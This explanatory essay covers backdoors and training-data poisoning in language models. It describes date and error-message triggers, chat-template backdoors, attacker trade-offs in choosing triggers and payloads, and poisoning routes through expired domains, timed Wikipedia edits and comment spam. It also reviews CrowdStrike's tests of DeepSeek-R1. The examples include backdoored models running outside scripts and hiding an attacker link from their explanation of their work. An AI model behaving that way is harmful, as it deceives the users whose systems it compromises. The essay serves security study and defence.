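*Lazarus*, a backdoor technique that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated in November 2026, can use an ordinary error message as its trigger. He planted the backdoor by editing the model's weights, without any training. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how he changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion parameters and asked it to repair a server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server refused a connection, the model told the terminal to download and run an outside script. The trigger was still a fixed message, but neither the attacker nor the user had typed it.

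ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives another of Papailiopoulos's examples, a backdoor that fires starting in 2027. A date trigger lets the attacker choose when the backdoor fires without having to reach anyone, but every copy of the model would start misbehaving at about the same time.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor that developers set off themselves with a natural phrase asking the model to get an app ready for production. The attacker hides the backdoor in the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and arranges messages into the format the model needs. When the phrase appears, the template adds a hidden instruction, and the model links the app to a script on the attacker's server. The model's explanation of its work did not mention the link. In five trials without the phrase,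 the researchers found nothing unusual in the generated files. The attack does not change the model's weights, so scanning them would not reveal it.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, suggests that a backdoor could fire on files from one codebase. The people who maintain that code would then set it off by doing their jobs. AISLE calls this trigger a concept rather than a fixed token, but code from one project also tends to share names and phrases, which Schuster and colleagues used to target particular projects.

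| How the trigger arrives | Triggers that suit it | What the attacker controls | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker types it | Rare string | When it fires and on which text | It works only on systems the attacker can use |
| The attacker plants it | Rare string | Where the string appears | The victim's agent has to read that text |
| A user or the setting supplies it | Topic, everyday string, length, date | Which users or situations are likely to set it off | Testers may set it off, and the attacker can't call it back |

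### What a rare string gives the attacker

A trigger that users supply can also reach testers. Suppose it appears in a share q of ordinary requests and a developer tries m requests before releasing the model. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a backdoor's trigger is a subject that comes up in one request in 10,000, and the developer tries 50,000 requests, the chance that at least one raises the subject is 99.3%. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in ordinary text, the chance that ordinary requests will include it is zero. Hu and colleagues' models almost never produced the payload without their rare trigger string.

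Whether the tester notices anything depends on the payload. A program can search a model's output for commands that download and run scripts, but a slightly unflattering answer about a politician may look normal. An attacker with a drastic payload is therefore better off using a rare string as the trigger, and should use a common subject only with a mild payload. The file path is an exception, because it may be common on one company's machines and rare everywhere else. An attacker who finds such a trigger can use a drastic payload with little risk that an outside tester will see it.

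The two kinds of trigger also leave different evidence. Until someone uses a rare-string backdoor, the model shows no odd behaviour for its maker to explain. After an attack, the string may be in a log next to the payload, and an investigator can replay it. With a subject trigger, anyone can see the slanted answers, but it is hard to prove that someone intended them, because honest text can also be one-sided.

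### Getting poison into a training crawl

All these attackers first have to plant the backdoor, and early researchers mostly assumed that attackers could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on large public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. When a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy listed domains that have expired and replace the content at those addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

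To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, they bought some of the expired domains, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker could also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Training sets use copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month, working through the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker changed an article just before it was copied, the copy would keep the change even after editors removed it from the live site, as they usually do with vandalism within minutes.

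To see whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one match in one dataset, a domain owned by a speculator showing advertisements, and none in a much larger dataset. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted checks that reveal altered files.

Text for language models comes mostly from stored web crawls, where buying an expired domain does not change the copy already saved. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, would end up in training data:

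P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would mean trying about 190,000. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this.

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. The comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words, and they didn't test whether 250 comments of that length would plant a backdoor. For ethical reasons, they replaced existing comments in saved pages rather than posting on live sites, so spam filters and moderators had no chance to block the poison. Their filtering figure comes from one open pipeline, and other developers may filter more or less strictly.

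One of their tests measured how much poison survives when a language model rewrites web pages before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed the poison that relied on unnatural strings, including the kind meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting is meant to keep a text's meaning, so poison that works through meaning has an advantage here that most screening tests don't measure.

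Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. As in the similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they inserted no trigger string, and any question comparing the two companies could bring out the preference.

| Model size | Increase in preference after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
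| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

These results compare models trained on text that was 0.1% poisoned with clean models of the same size. In the largest model, only 2.6 points of the effect remained after instruction tuning, which could be chance, since the test had just 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study larger models responded more strongly to triggers. The studies used different payloads and poison formats, and the models here were much smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for leading systems.

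### Demonstrations and incidents

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about attacks on coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which, like *Lazarus*, is a laboratory demonstration. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

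Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that calling these models sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", although he thinks the research justifies preparing. Microsoft recommends having AI agents audit a model's weights, but Kirkwood objected that Microsoft gave no detection or false-alarm rates for them. Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. That should work well against *Lazarus*, which makes large changes to a few weights. A backdoor planted through ordinary fine-tuning, as in *Kerkoporta*, would probably be harder to detect, because fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights.

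Attackers have tampered with AI tools during the same months, but in these cases they used ordinary malware:

- On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available in the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours. It tried to give the attacker remote access to developers' computers. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it affected at most 5,000 Cursor users.
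- On November 17, someone published two releases of Microsoft's own toolkit for building agents that contained code to steal passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) puts the toolkit's downloads at about 192,500 a month.

In reports of the Claude Code incident, "backdoor" has its older meaning, a hidden way into a computer. The malicious code ran as soon as the software started, whatever the model did. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which can run when someone loads the model, from behaviour the model has learned. Malware scanners look for the malware, and wouldn't find a model that writes insecure code about a chosen subject.

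These incidents show that attackers can get into the channels through which developers obtain AI tools. Someone who can replace a software package might also be able to replace a file of model weights. But many attackers may have little reason to use a backdoored model, because malware works immediately on every machine that runs it, without waiting for a trigger or depending on whether a model has learned that trigger properly.

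None of these reports confirms a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a released model and passing it off as clean. Gaperon's triggers don't count, because its developers disclosed them. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Carlini and colleagues searched for just one kind of attack, and the available scanners mainly look for fixed strings, so a trigger based on subject matter could easily go undetected.

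### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

The closest thing to a subject trigger in a released model comes from a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with a system prompt that could also name a client and a place. It tried 121 such combinations and repeated every prompt five times. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. A human analyst checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

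Without any politically sensitive words, 19% of the answers had severe flaws. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct as a ratio, but the difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more flawed answers out of the 250 for each combination. Among 121 combinations, an occasional gap of that size could be chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

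This resembles a backdoor with a meaning-based trigger in several ways. The subject is unrelated to the coding task. Ordinary developers would supply it by describing their own organisation, and a standard coding benchmark would probably never mention it. The payload, insecure code, is the same as in Anthropic's sleeper agents. However, the prompts used the names, so the model may have responded to the words rather than the subjects they stand for. A prompt that described Lhasa without naming Tibet would help show which.

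A backdoor also needs someone to have chosen the condition, and CrowdStrike found no sign that anyone did. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate these names with something bad, which could have affected its code by accident. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know the cause.

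The size of the effect can't show whether someone planted it deliberately. Planted strings often work nearly every time, but planted subject triggers can be weak too, as Virtual Prompt Injection was when its subject was abortion. The behaviour alone can't show intent either, as Khaddaj and colleagues argued about backdoors in general. Records of DeepSeek's training data, or earlier checkpoints that showed when the effect appeared, would be much better evidence.

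DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes it planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the weights. The refusals more plausibly result from deliberate training than the insecure code does, but users can see a refusal, so it is a poor way to hide an attack.

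CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's open model Llama on R1's answers. It often showed even stronger biases than R1. If the original Llama didn't already have these biases, the smaller model learned them from R1's answers, and any model trained on another model's output could pick up a similar trigger that nobody chose.
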